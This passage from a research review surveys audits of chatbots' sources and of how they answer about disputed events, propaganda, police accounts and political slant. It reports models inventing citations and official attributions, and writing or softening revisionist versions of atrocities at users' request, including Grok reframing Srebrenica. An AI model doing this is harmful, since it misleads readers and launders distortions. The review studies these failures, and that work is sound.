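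News made up 18% to 20% of the citations from OpenAI's models, about twice the share for the other models. These news citations were also concentrated in fewer outlets. The 20 most cited outlets received 67.3% of them, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. Both are news agencies, whose reports other newsrooms reprint, and they often publish official statements within hours, usually with attribution. A model that depends on them will tend to start from the mainstream account.

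Older audits that Yang reviews also found more journalism than official material. In a 2024 study, Li and Sinnamon asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity 48 questions of public interest. US commercial and news sites dominated the sources, with little from governments or universities. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 election in five languages. Copilot relied heavily on professional news outlets, especially British and American ones, but often summarised their articles wrongly or credited them to the wrong source.

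#### How often chatbots cite press releases

Academic studies rarely count press releases separately. The most detailed figures come from Muck Rack, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software to public-relations departments, including a tool for tracking how brands appear in chatbots' answers. According to its *What is AI Reading?* (2025), which covers more than a million links, press releases rose from 1.2% of citations in July 2025 to about 6% in December. Journalism accounted for about a quarter.

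The rise in press release citations didn't last. The next edition covered more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and put journalism's share at 27%. According to a passage from that edition quoted in *What is AI actually reading* (McCormick, 2026), press releases had fallen back to near their July 2025 level, mostly because ChatGPT cited them less often. One company's changes to its product can thus multiply or shrink the share of press releases within months.

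These figures are a poor guide to contested events. Muck Rack's sample questions are mostly about shopping and brands, such as where to buy footballs or what a coffee maker's warranty covers. The press-release category also misses much of what institutions publish about themselves. PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today* reports that corporate blogs and other corporate content made up 24% of citations, while press releases made up 1.1%. Some of that corporate content is about other companies, but Muck Rack notes that chatbots usually cite the brand's own site for factual questions about a product. For questions about government, they tend to cite official sites or large news outlets. A police statement on a town's website could be counted as either "government" or "press release".

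Official statements could also have a large influence even if press releases make up a small share of citations. If a chatbot cites a local news report that consists mostly of a police press release, Muck Rack counts the citation as journalism. To measure the release's influence, researchers would have to compare the cited articles with the original statement, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state news.

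#### Citations to articles that don't exist

Counting citations only makes sense if the model read the pages it cites, which a model without search can't do. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three older models without search tools to support or rebut 12 political claims, using headlines from ten listed news outlets. Of the 4,096 complete citations from GPT-4o mini, 3,990 matched no headline the researchers could find. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku were similar, though both often left out the headline or the outlet.

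Some answers named sources that weren't on the list, including the US Department of Homeland Security and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A government agency is the natural authority for some of the claims, such as the number of births in a year. But when a model without search writes "according to Homeland Security", the department may never have said it, and an invented attribution makes an answer look more official than its evidence justifies.

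#### When the search finds the wrong page

Models usually repeat the information on the pages they retrieve. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, 2,100 in all. The best four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. Of the 1,497 errors, 71.5% happened because the search found nothing useful or found a page on the same topic with different details. Only 8.2% happened because the model overrode the evidence it had retrieved.

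For example, one BBC question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article said 7%, but models answered from English-language maritime sites, which gave 10% to 12%. If a search returns only the police version of a shooting, the same tendency would lead a chatbot to repeat that version, whatever sources the model prefers. This is an inference, because each BBC question had one correct answer and none required a chatbot to weigh conflicting accounts.

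Different chatbots' searches return different pages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues think the differences reflect which companies respect the BBC's restrictions on crawlers as much as how well their searches work. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and their accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. An answer to a question in Hindi may therefore leave out a witness who spoke only to a Hindi newspaper.

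The chatbots also cited state-run and state-funded outlets. Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, was one of the ten most cited sites overall, which is less surprising given that a sixth of the questions were in Turkish. For Arabic questions, GPT-4o mini relied mainly on Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and also cited the Arabic site of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The citation counts don't show whether the chatbots used these outlets for their governments' versions of events or for uncontroversial facts.

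Live search doesn't protect a chatbot from a misleading question. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped small false details into their questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A question such as "Why did the driver in Port Ellery accelerate at the officers?" contains a disputed claim. Disputed claims are probably harder to catch than false ones because the search will return pages that support them.

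## What audits of answers about disputed events have found

Audits of real events can show what a model says about, for example, the Korean War or last month's missile strike, which Schuster and colleagues' experiment with fictional subjects could not. Most of these audits test governments' versions of history or propaganda from foreign states, and few test accounts from police forces or companies.

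### Two governments, two versions

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) covers 109 events from 55 conflicts, such as the First Opium War and the Iranian Crisis of 1946. Each event involved two of four countries: Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. For each event, the researchers prepared a neutral description and a statement of each country's view. After reading all three texts, a model could choose one statement as correct, answer that both were wrong or misleading, or answer that both were equally correct.

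The study tested GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, Qwen2.5 72B from China's Alibaba and GigaChat-Max from Russia's Sber. The table shows their choices for the 14 events that set the United States against China. The researchers asked about each event three times, so each row represents 42 answers.

| Model | American view | Chinese view | Both wrong | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
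| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% |

A bias toward the developer's country doesn't explain this pattern. Llama, an American model, often called both views correct, and the Russian model chose the American view in 64% of its answers about disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union.

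The 81% for GPT-4o mini may not show a strong American bias, because nobody independently judged which statement fitted the evidence better. If the American statement was more accurate for 11 of the 14 events, the model's score would be about right. Writing quality could also have affected the score, because language models drafted some of the statements before the researchers edited them. Both options were national viewpoints, so no model could choose an account from villagers or prisoners over a state's. The researchers note that their material on the Korean War includes no Korean perspective.

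In the main test, the statements carried no country names. When the researchers added the correct names, GigaChat's preference for the American view fell from 71.4% to 14.3%, and it mostly answered that both views were correct. When they swapped the names, for example by labelling the Chinese view as American, "both wrong" became the most common answer for the other three models. A model that relied on the name alone would have kept choosing the label of the country it favoured. The models may have detected that the statements didn't match the countries, although Salnikov and colleagues suggest they were confused. Telling GPT-4o mini to be unbiased had little effect, and a similar instruction failed to remove preferences between news outlets.

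Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used invented incidents in *Poli-Bias* to avoid the question of which side was right. They wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. One prompt might describe Russian forces attacking Ukraine, and the other would describe Ukrainian forces doing the same to Russia. A language model compared each pair of answers on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, giving up to 3 points for inconsistency on each, for a maximum of 15.

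Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers ran the same test with fictional countries and with pairs such as France and Germany. All seven open-weight models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about these controls, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. The differences were mostly in wording and in who was blamed. The gaps are modest, but the facts in each pair were identical, so the evidence can't justify them. The gaps don't show deference to official accounts, because the scenarios include no account for the model to accept or reject.

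### When the government's version is the distorted one

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, built HistoricalMisinfo, a set of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has two reference texts, one based on mainstream scholarship and the other on a documented distortion promoted by a government or an ideological movement. For example, when a waste tank exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union in 1957 and spread radiation across the Urals, Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

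University historians contradict the government on an event like this. Both accounts are institutional, so a model can't follow every institution, and the test shows which one it follows.

The researchers requested an account of each event in 11 formats, including a plain question, a fact check, a textbook passage and a museum label. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the scholarly text. In a second round, the prompts asked for the revisionist version. The table shows how often the answers failed to match the scholarly account.

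| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When requests were neutral, even the weakest model sided with the scholars about two-thirds of the time, which is evidence against a general habit of repeating government accounts. The failure count also overstates how often models adopted the distorted version, because some failures came from ignorance. When asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model invented a dam burst that killed hundreds of people, which no Soviet official had ever claimed.

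Answers that presented the revisionist version as fact made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failures. For Mistral 7B, which had the highest rate, that is about 1.3% of all its answers. Models more often softened the event or left out its worst facts, as when a genocide is called "population displacement during conflict", an example the researchers give. Such answers accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures. John Elder's statement on George Floyd misled readers in the same way. In 44.7% of its failures, Grok 3 mini treated the scholarly and revisionist versions as equally valid, or gave opposing arguments without saying which was right.

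The number of failures depended heavily on the format requested. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most failures, while fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages produced the fewest. Some of these failures come from the task itself, since a debate prompt requires arguments on both sides.

The exact rates are less reliable than the ranking of the models. GPT-4.1 mini failed 8.3% of the time according to one judge and 28.2% according to another. The judges' majority verdict matched that of most human raters 86.2% of the time, in a check of only 30 answers. No professional historian helped write the reference texts. Seven countries account for 84.2% of the events, and Iran's failure rate, the highest of any country, is based on a single event.

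A bigger limitation for measuring deference is that the researchers chose only events with a documented distortion, so a model that rejected every government's account, true or false, would do well. Historians have also had decades to correct the record on many of these events, so the scholarly version is probably well represented in the training data, whereas a police shooting from last week has no such literature.

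*High-Risk Memories?* (2026) asked Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, including who killed the victims, who bore the guilt and how many people died, which is often the most disputed fact about a war. The study warns about factual distortion and about moralising answers, which can repeat the language of people who exploit these memories and rank one group's suffering above another's. Bing Chat and Bard have since become Copilot and Gemini, so the audit is useful mainly for its questions.

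### How much a user can change the answer

The failure rates of 80.7% to 96.9% in HistoricalMisinfo measure how often models did what a prompt asked. One prompt asked for a social media post defending a country against "false accusations" about an event, and a model that wrote the post failed the test. These rates don't show which version a model gives to someone who only asks what happened. Ortu and colleagues treat the compliance as a serious weakness, and such a post could circulate without the prompt that produced it. Salnikov and colleagues found the same compliance when they told models to answer as "a Chinese patriot". In disputes between China and the United States, GPT-4o mini chose the Chinese view in 19.0% of its answers without that instruction and 95.2% with it.

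*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) describes a user asking Grok 4 to revise a summary of the Srebrenica genocide by removing the genocide framing from the opening and presenting it as an open question. Grok retitled the piece "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the word "genocide" to a later section, where it presented the term as one perspective among others. Two international courts have ruled that the killings were a genocide, so in this case the model weakened an institution's finding at the user's request. In that study, pressure from users triggered more failures than any other factor for every model tested.

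### Whether models favour their own country's leader

A model might accept its home government's account of events because it is biased towards that government. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, tested for this bias by asking GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The questions covered the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

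Home-country bias was weak. All four models generally rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above neutral, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. Mistral didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very positively, although its owner, Elon Musk, had criticised him. DeepSeek came closest to favouring its own country's leader. It rated Xi Jinping much higher than the Western models did, but still rated Macron above Xi. It also rated Xi and China higher when the researchers asked in Chinese, which is consistent with the Nature study's results.

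To test whether a favourable view leads models to accept false claims, the researchers then assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o a rating for one leader and asked how far each agreed with false statements. Some statements were flattering, such as the claim that Putin rides bears, and others were hostile, such as the claim that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. The higher the assigned rating, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods depended much less on the rating, and DeepSeek rejected those about Xi and Macron whatever the rating.

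Because the researchers assigned the ratings, this result mostly shows that a model can consistently play the role of an admirer. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's unprompted rating of Xi leads it to accept Beijing's account of a particular protest or accident. Testing that would require comparing the models' unprompted ratings with their answers about real incidents.

### False stories from foreign governments

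NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers more recent events. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two English questions about each of 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

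NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the beginning, analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot tested on the question rejected its premise.

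Some failed answers still contained useful warnings. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR also found that the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, which failed when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the failed answers still gave helpful context.

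Two NewsGuard investigations found further problems, especially with Chinese chatbots. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves the official story uncorrected but doesn't endorse it.

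One chatbot may repeat a false story that another questions. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT's answer warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. But NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, answering in Mandarin, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Copilot repeated the story from a fake news site reportedly under Chinese government control.

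The good results in NPR's test show that Western chatbots don't automatically believe governments, but they show less about whether chatbots weigh evidence independently. Ukraine's government and most English-language news organisations also rejected the Kremlin's story about the monastery, so a chatbot that followed the mainstream account would have passed. Because all 15 stories were false, a chatbot could also have passed by distrusting the Chinese, Iranian and Russian governments completely. A harder test would include true claims by those governments and false claims by the American or British government.

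### Fake images and the first hours

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a test of chatbots in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their article. They found 39 major errors in five months. They didn't report how many questions they had asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

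Most of the errors involved fake or miscaptioned images. Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fabricated photograph of an Iranian children's funeral, and Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. Two other errors involved official bodies. One Gemini model invented statements by City of York Council about flag displays. In an incident Full Fact had reported earlier, Grok was instead too sceptical of an official source, wrongly saying that a video of a London rally shared by the Metropolitan Police was from 2020.

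Publishing a fact check often improved the models' answers, but not always. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real answered correctly afterwards, while two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth real. Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. OpenAI made a similar objection and added that the questions had included links to social media posts instead of the images.

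Models did better on stable subjects. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a benchmark in which researchers asked models 22 questions about civic subjects, such as voter ID and asylum support, every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the central misinformation in the sensitive questions, though some gave outdated figures or applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country.

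In the first hours after an incident, a chatbot may contradict every party. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) records that Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI gave false and contradictory accounts after the American activist was killed, including denials that anyone had shot him and wrong names for the suspect. An audit that counted all errors together would not distinguish these errors from deference to officials.

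### Armies, police and companies

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) is the closest audit to a test of how models treat security forces. The researchers gave models 1,000 descriptions of events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, half involving state forces such as soldiers and police. The descriptions came from ACLED, a database of political violence whose staff classify each event. The models had to assign each event to one of six categories, including battles, protests and violence against civilians. The researchers tested four general models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and two models they had trained on ACLED's African data.

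In Nigeria, every model chose "violence against civilians" less often when the event involved state forces, by 18 to 36 percentage points. Muki and Owolabi interpret this as a bias in favour of the state. But the two specially trained models also had gaps of about 31 points, even though they classified 97% of events correctly. Most of the gap probably exists because ACLED records more attacks on civilians by non-state groups in this sample.

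A fairer comparison uses only events that ACLED classified as attacks on civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B recognised these attacks 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces were involved, and OLMo 2 7B 12.5 points less often. Gemma and Llama showed no significant difference. In Cameroon, OLMo recognised attacks by the state 8.9 points more often than other attacks. The models also made errors that would make armed forces look worse. For example, Gemma labelled 18.3% of Cameroon's battles as attacks on civilians, but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle.

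The researchers also changed the named source. Adding "Government officials stated that" to descriptions from Cameroon changed the model's label in two of six cases, and adding "Human rights organizations documented that" changed it in one of six. Neutral edits changed 12.2% of labels, so these samples are much too small to show an effect. Loaded wording had a clearer effect, at least in Nigeria, where adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits.

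However, each model only classified one finished description. It was not given the army's denial alongside a survivor's testimony or asked to write its own account, so these results don't show whether a model defaults to an army's version of events.

The available evidence on police killings is anecdotal. In January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. IBTimes UK reported that Homeland Security officials cited self-defence. The Daily Beast described screenshots in which ChatGPT told a user that the agents "escalated a chaotic stop" and fired "as the woman tried to leave". Katie Miller, a former aide to Donald Trump, called the chatbot "dangerously woke".

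In the quoted lines, ChatGPT gave the critics' version as fact after referring generally to "available video and reporting". This is a counterexample to the idea that chatbots always follow official accounts. But one user's screenshots can't establish a default, especially when earlier messages might have influenced the answer.

None of these audits tests how chatbots answer neutral questions about a set of incidents in which police and witnesses disagree, and a published audit that does is hard to find. None covers company accounts of accidents either. Full Fact's *Fact check* on Google Lens included videos that supposedly showed the Air India crash of June 2025, but it tested whether the AI summaries recognised misleading footage, not how they explained the crash.

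### An audit of police and company accounts

An audit that filled this gap would need both incidents where later evidence upheld the official account and incidents where it overturned that account. If the audit included only overturned accounts, a model that always disbelieved the police would get a perfect score. For each incident, the researchers should choose a specific disputed claim, such as "the car was moving", that was settled by video, physical evidence or a court in which both sides could present their case. An internal police review would not be independent enough.

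The same design works for other institutions. A company may say that a fire released no toxic gas, and independent measurements may later confirm or refute this. An army may deny a strike or give a low casualty count, and investigators may later find weapon fragments or identify the dead.

The hardest part would be matching incidents where the police statement was false with incidents where it was true. Reporters usually write more about the false statements, so a model's answers could seem skeptical of the police only because its training data contained more about those incidents. Researchers should match incidents by type, year, country, whether there was video and the number of news reports. They should also include many obscure cases, where the official version may make up most of the available text.

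Each question should be as neutral as "What happened on Mill Road in Port Ellery on 3 March?" Asking "Why did police shoot the driver?" or "Why did the driver attack?" would test something else, because each question assumes part of the answer. The researchers should ask in several wordings, always in a new conversation. They should run the audit once without search, to test what the model learned in training, and then with each of two fixed sets of documents, one limited to what was available in the first week and one that adds the later findings. They can then judge each answer by the evidence the model had.

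Coders who don't know how the dispute ended would score the four ways in which an answer can favour an account. Applied to the three invented answers about Port Ellery from the beginning of this subject, the scores look like this:

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the disputed police claim as fact | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the police account first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
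| Police share of the words spent on either account | 100% | 92% | 47% |
| Uses "officer-involved shooting" | Yes | Yes | No |

Adding these into one total would hide the differences. Answer B avoids the most serious fault but has all the others. Researchers could test whether the order matters by asking readers after each answer which version they believed.

For claims stated as fact, the main comparison would be between errors in each direction:

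D = P(states the official version as fact, when it was later overturned) − P(states the rival version as fact, when the official one was later upheld)

Suppose the audit has 100 overturned cases and 100 upheld ones. If a model wrongly states the official version as fact in 24 of the overturned cases and the rival version as fact in 6 of the upheld ones, D is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points towards the official side.

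A positive D would not always be a fault. If the police are usually right, a careful reader who has only first-week reports will wrongly favour the police more often than wrongly go against them. The researchers couldn't estimate how often the police are right from two groups of equal size, so they would also need a random sample of incidents. But when the documents include decisive evidence, a large D in either direction would be hard to justify.

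With 100 incidents in each group, the margin of error on those 18 points would be about 10 points either way. Quadrupling the number of incidents would halve it. Asking about the same 200 incidents many more times would reduce random variation between answers but couldn't make up for having too few incidents.

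## Why audits of political slant answer a different question

Tests of *political slant*, a lean towards one side of a left-right scale, are far more common than audits of answers about disputed events, partly for political reasons. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that Anthropic publicised its chatbot's neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it calls "woke AI".

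Slant audits mostly test a model's views on policies and values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about that, but whether the invented driver in Port Ellery drove at the officers is a question of fact. A model's political slant therefore doesn't necessarily predict how it treats official accounts, and we can't assume from these results that a left-leaning model will doubt the police.

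### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The possible answers are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the model on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

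Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much a model's result on the Political Compass Test depends on the answer format. Of the 12 studies they reviewed that had used the test on language models, 10 forced the models to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues offered ten models the same options without forcing a choice, five gave a usable answer to at most one statement, and even the most compliant failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63% set out arguments for both sides, which may be a sensible way to answer but can't be scored on the test.

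They then forced two models to choose an answer and changed only the wording of the question. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its position on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. When they let the models write freely, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 23. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so some of the multiple-choice answers probably came from a tendency to agree.

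Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass however the researchers worded the question, though how far they leaned varied. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier work by David Rozado that found the same direction of bias across several questionnaires. But it accepts that forced choices can't capture a model's open-ended reasoning.

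News outlets still report on forced-choice tests. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch story about a test on nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Researchers at the design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%.

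OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton, provides independent evidence for this. In the last days before the same elections, 160 people asked ChatGPT questions from their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The 97% shows a real tendency in GPT-6.1 Sol, but ordinary users would rarely see it in that form.

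### Writing about political issues

A more realistic method is to ask for the kinds of text people actually request and score which side each text takes. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and removed the original topics. They combined these requests with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to make about 2.49 million prompts. They ran about a quarter of these prompts on eight models, and another model rated each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con".

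Even with neutral wording, every model took a consistent position on at least 70% of the issues, counting neutrality as a position. GPT-4o mini was consistently for or against 111 of the 212 issues. Hardly anyone wants balance on some of these, such as domestic violence, but others, such as gender-inclusive language, are contested.

To measure partisan slant, the researchers calculated a score for each issue:

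s = share of texts in favour − share of texts against

They calculated the same score for American voters from answers on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. The score runs from −1 to 1. On the death penalty, for example, Democratic voters were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models mostly wrote against it (about −0.5). The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues that could be matched. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

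This is strong evidence that the models leaned left on those issues, but 20 issues may not represent American politics, and iSideWith's voters are volunteers. The result also depends on the country. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 Swedish issues. Most of the models landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

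IssueBench includes 15 historical topics, such as the Yugoslav Wars, but it rates whether a text is for or against its topic. Two essays that both condemn a war could get the same rating while giving opposite accounts of who started it.

### Readers' ratings

Another way to measure slant is to ask readers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw it in seven. Readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral.

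Since Democrats also perceived a left-leaning slant, Republican suspicion can't explain the whole result. But the ratings don't measure accuracy. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words like "complex" and "balance", and readers rated them as less biased. An answer that kept calling the events at Port Ellery complex might be rated just as favorably after a video had settled what happened. Harrison reports Hall's own warning that what users find neutral may not be factually correct.

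Readers who rate answers on a left-right scale also cannot record deference to officials separately. If an answer only repeats the police version of a shooting, some readers will probably mark it as right-leaning, even if it contains no political opinion. The average rating would then mix political slant with deference to officials.

### Developers' own tests

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a strongly worded liberal question to a strongly worded conservative one. GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

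- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without good reason

The worst bias scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts drew out more bias than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but this figure covers all responses, including those to requests for recipes or code.

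OpenAI's test looks for answers that cover one side more fully than the other, which is close to what an audit of official accounts would measure. But OpenAI left out web search because it involves separate systems for choosing sources. A chatbot usually needs search to answer a question about a shooting last week, so the test omits the step at which a police press release might displace a witness's account.

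Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. A model does well if it gives both sides equally detailed and well-supported help. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

| Model | Even-handedness |
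|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic was still using this test in September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. With scores this high, the test can no longer show much difference between good models.

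Both companies used their own models as graders. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about the reader study, Hall objects that a model may not detect a bias it shares, and that models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with both companies.) Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

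Paired prompts can't show which version of an event a model gives by default. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay defending the Port Ellery officer and the other asks for an essay accusing him. A model that writes both equally well gets a perfect score, even though it might state the police version as fact whenever someone simply asks what happened.

The results for Grok show how much the method matters. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a rerun of the reader study in late summer 2025, in which Americans rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models. That November, Grok 4 came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, and a year later Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its forced answers. The company may have changed the model's politics between versions. But the first two results are compatible, because one model can give left-leaning answers to direct questions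 and still write equally good essays for either side.

### Slant and deference as separate axes

Left-right slant and deference to institutions can combine in four ways. Each cell of this table contains an invented answer to "What happened in Port Ellery?"

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the police version** | The driver accelerated at two officers, and one of them shot him. Towns should stop sending armed police to routine traffic stops. | The driver accelerated at two officers, and one of them shot him. Towns should give officers stronger legal protection when they defend themselves. |
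| **Rejects the police version** | The car was standing still when an officer shot the driver. Towns should stop sending armed police to routine traffic stops. | The car was standing still when an officer shot the driver. Towns should break the public-sector unions that protect bad employees. |

Each answer's opening sentence determines its row, and its policy proposal determines its column. The two left-leaning answers make the same proposal but disagree about whether the car was moving, so a slant audit would group them together and an audit of official accounts would separate them. All four answers are faulty because nobody has released video and the accounts conflict.

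A slant score would be a useful shortcut if left-leaning models nearly always doubted the police and right-leaning ones nearly always believed them, but the existing evidence points in both directions. In IssueBench, Llama models were closer to Democratic voters, which might suggest that they would doubt the police. Schuster and colleagues also included Llama models when they tested models with conflicting tables, and the combined ranking put government agencies above every other type of source. These two results don't show which tendency would be stronger in an answer about a police shooting.

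IssueBench provides a small piece of evidence that a model's partisan slant can vary separately from its treatment of institutions. All the models, including the Chinese model Qwen, expressed very similar positions on most issues. The two largest differences both concerned Chinese politics. Qwen was often neutral about internet restrictions in China, while the others were negative, and it usually wrote favourably about the country's political system. A score based on American parties would put Qwen close to the other models and miss its more favourable treatment of the Chinese government. These are opinions about institutions, though, so they don't show whether Qwen favours that government's account of a particular event.

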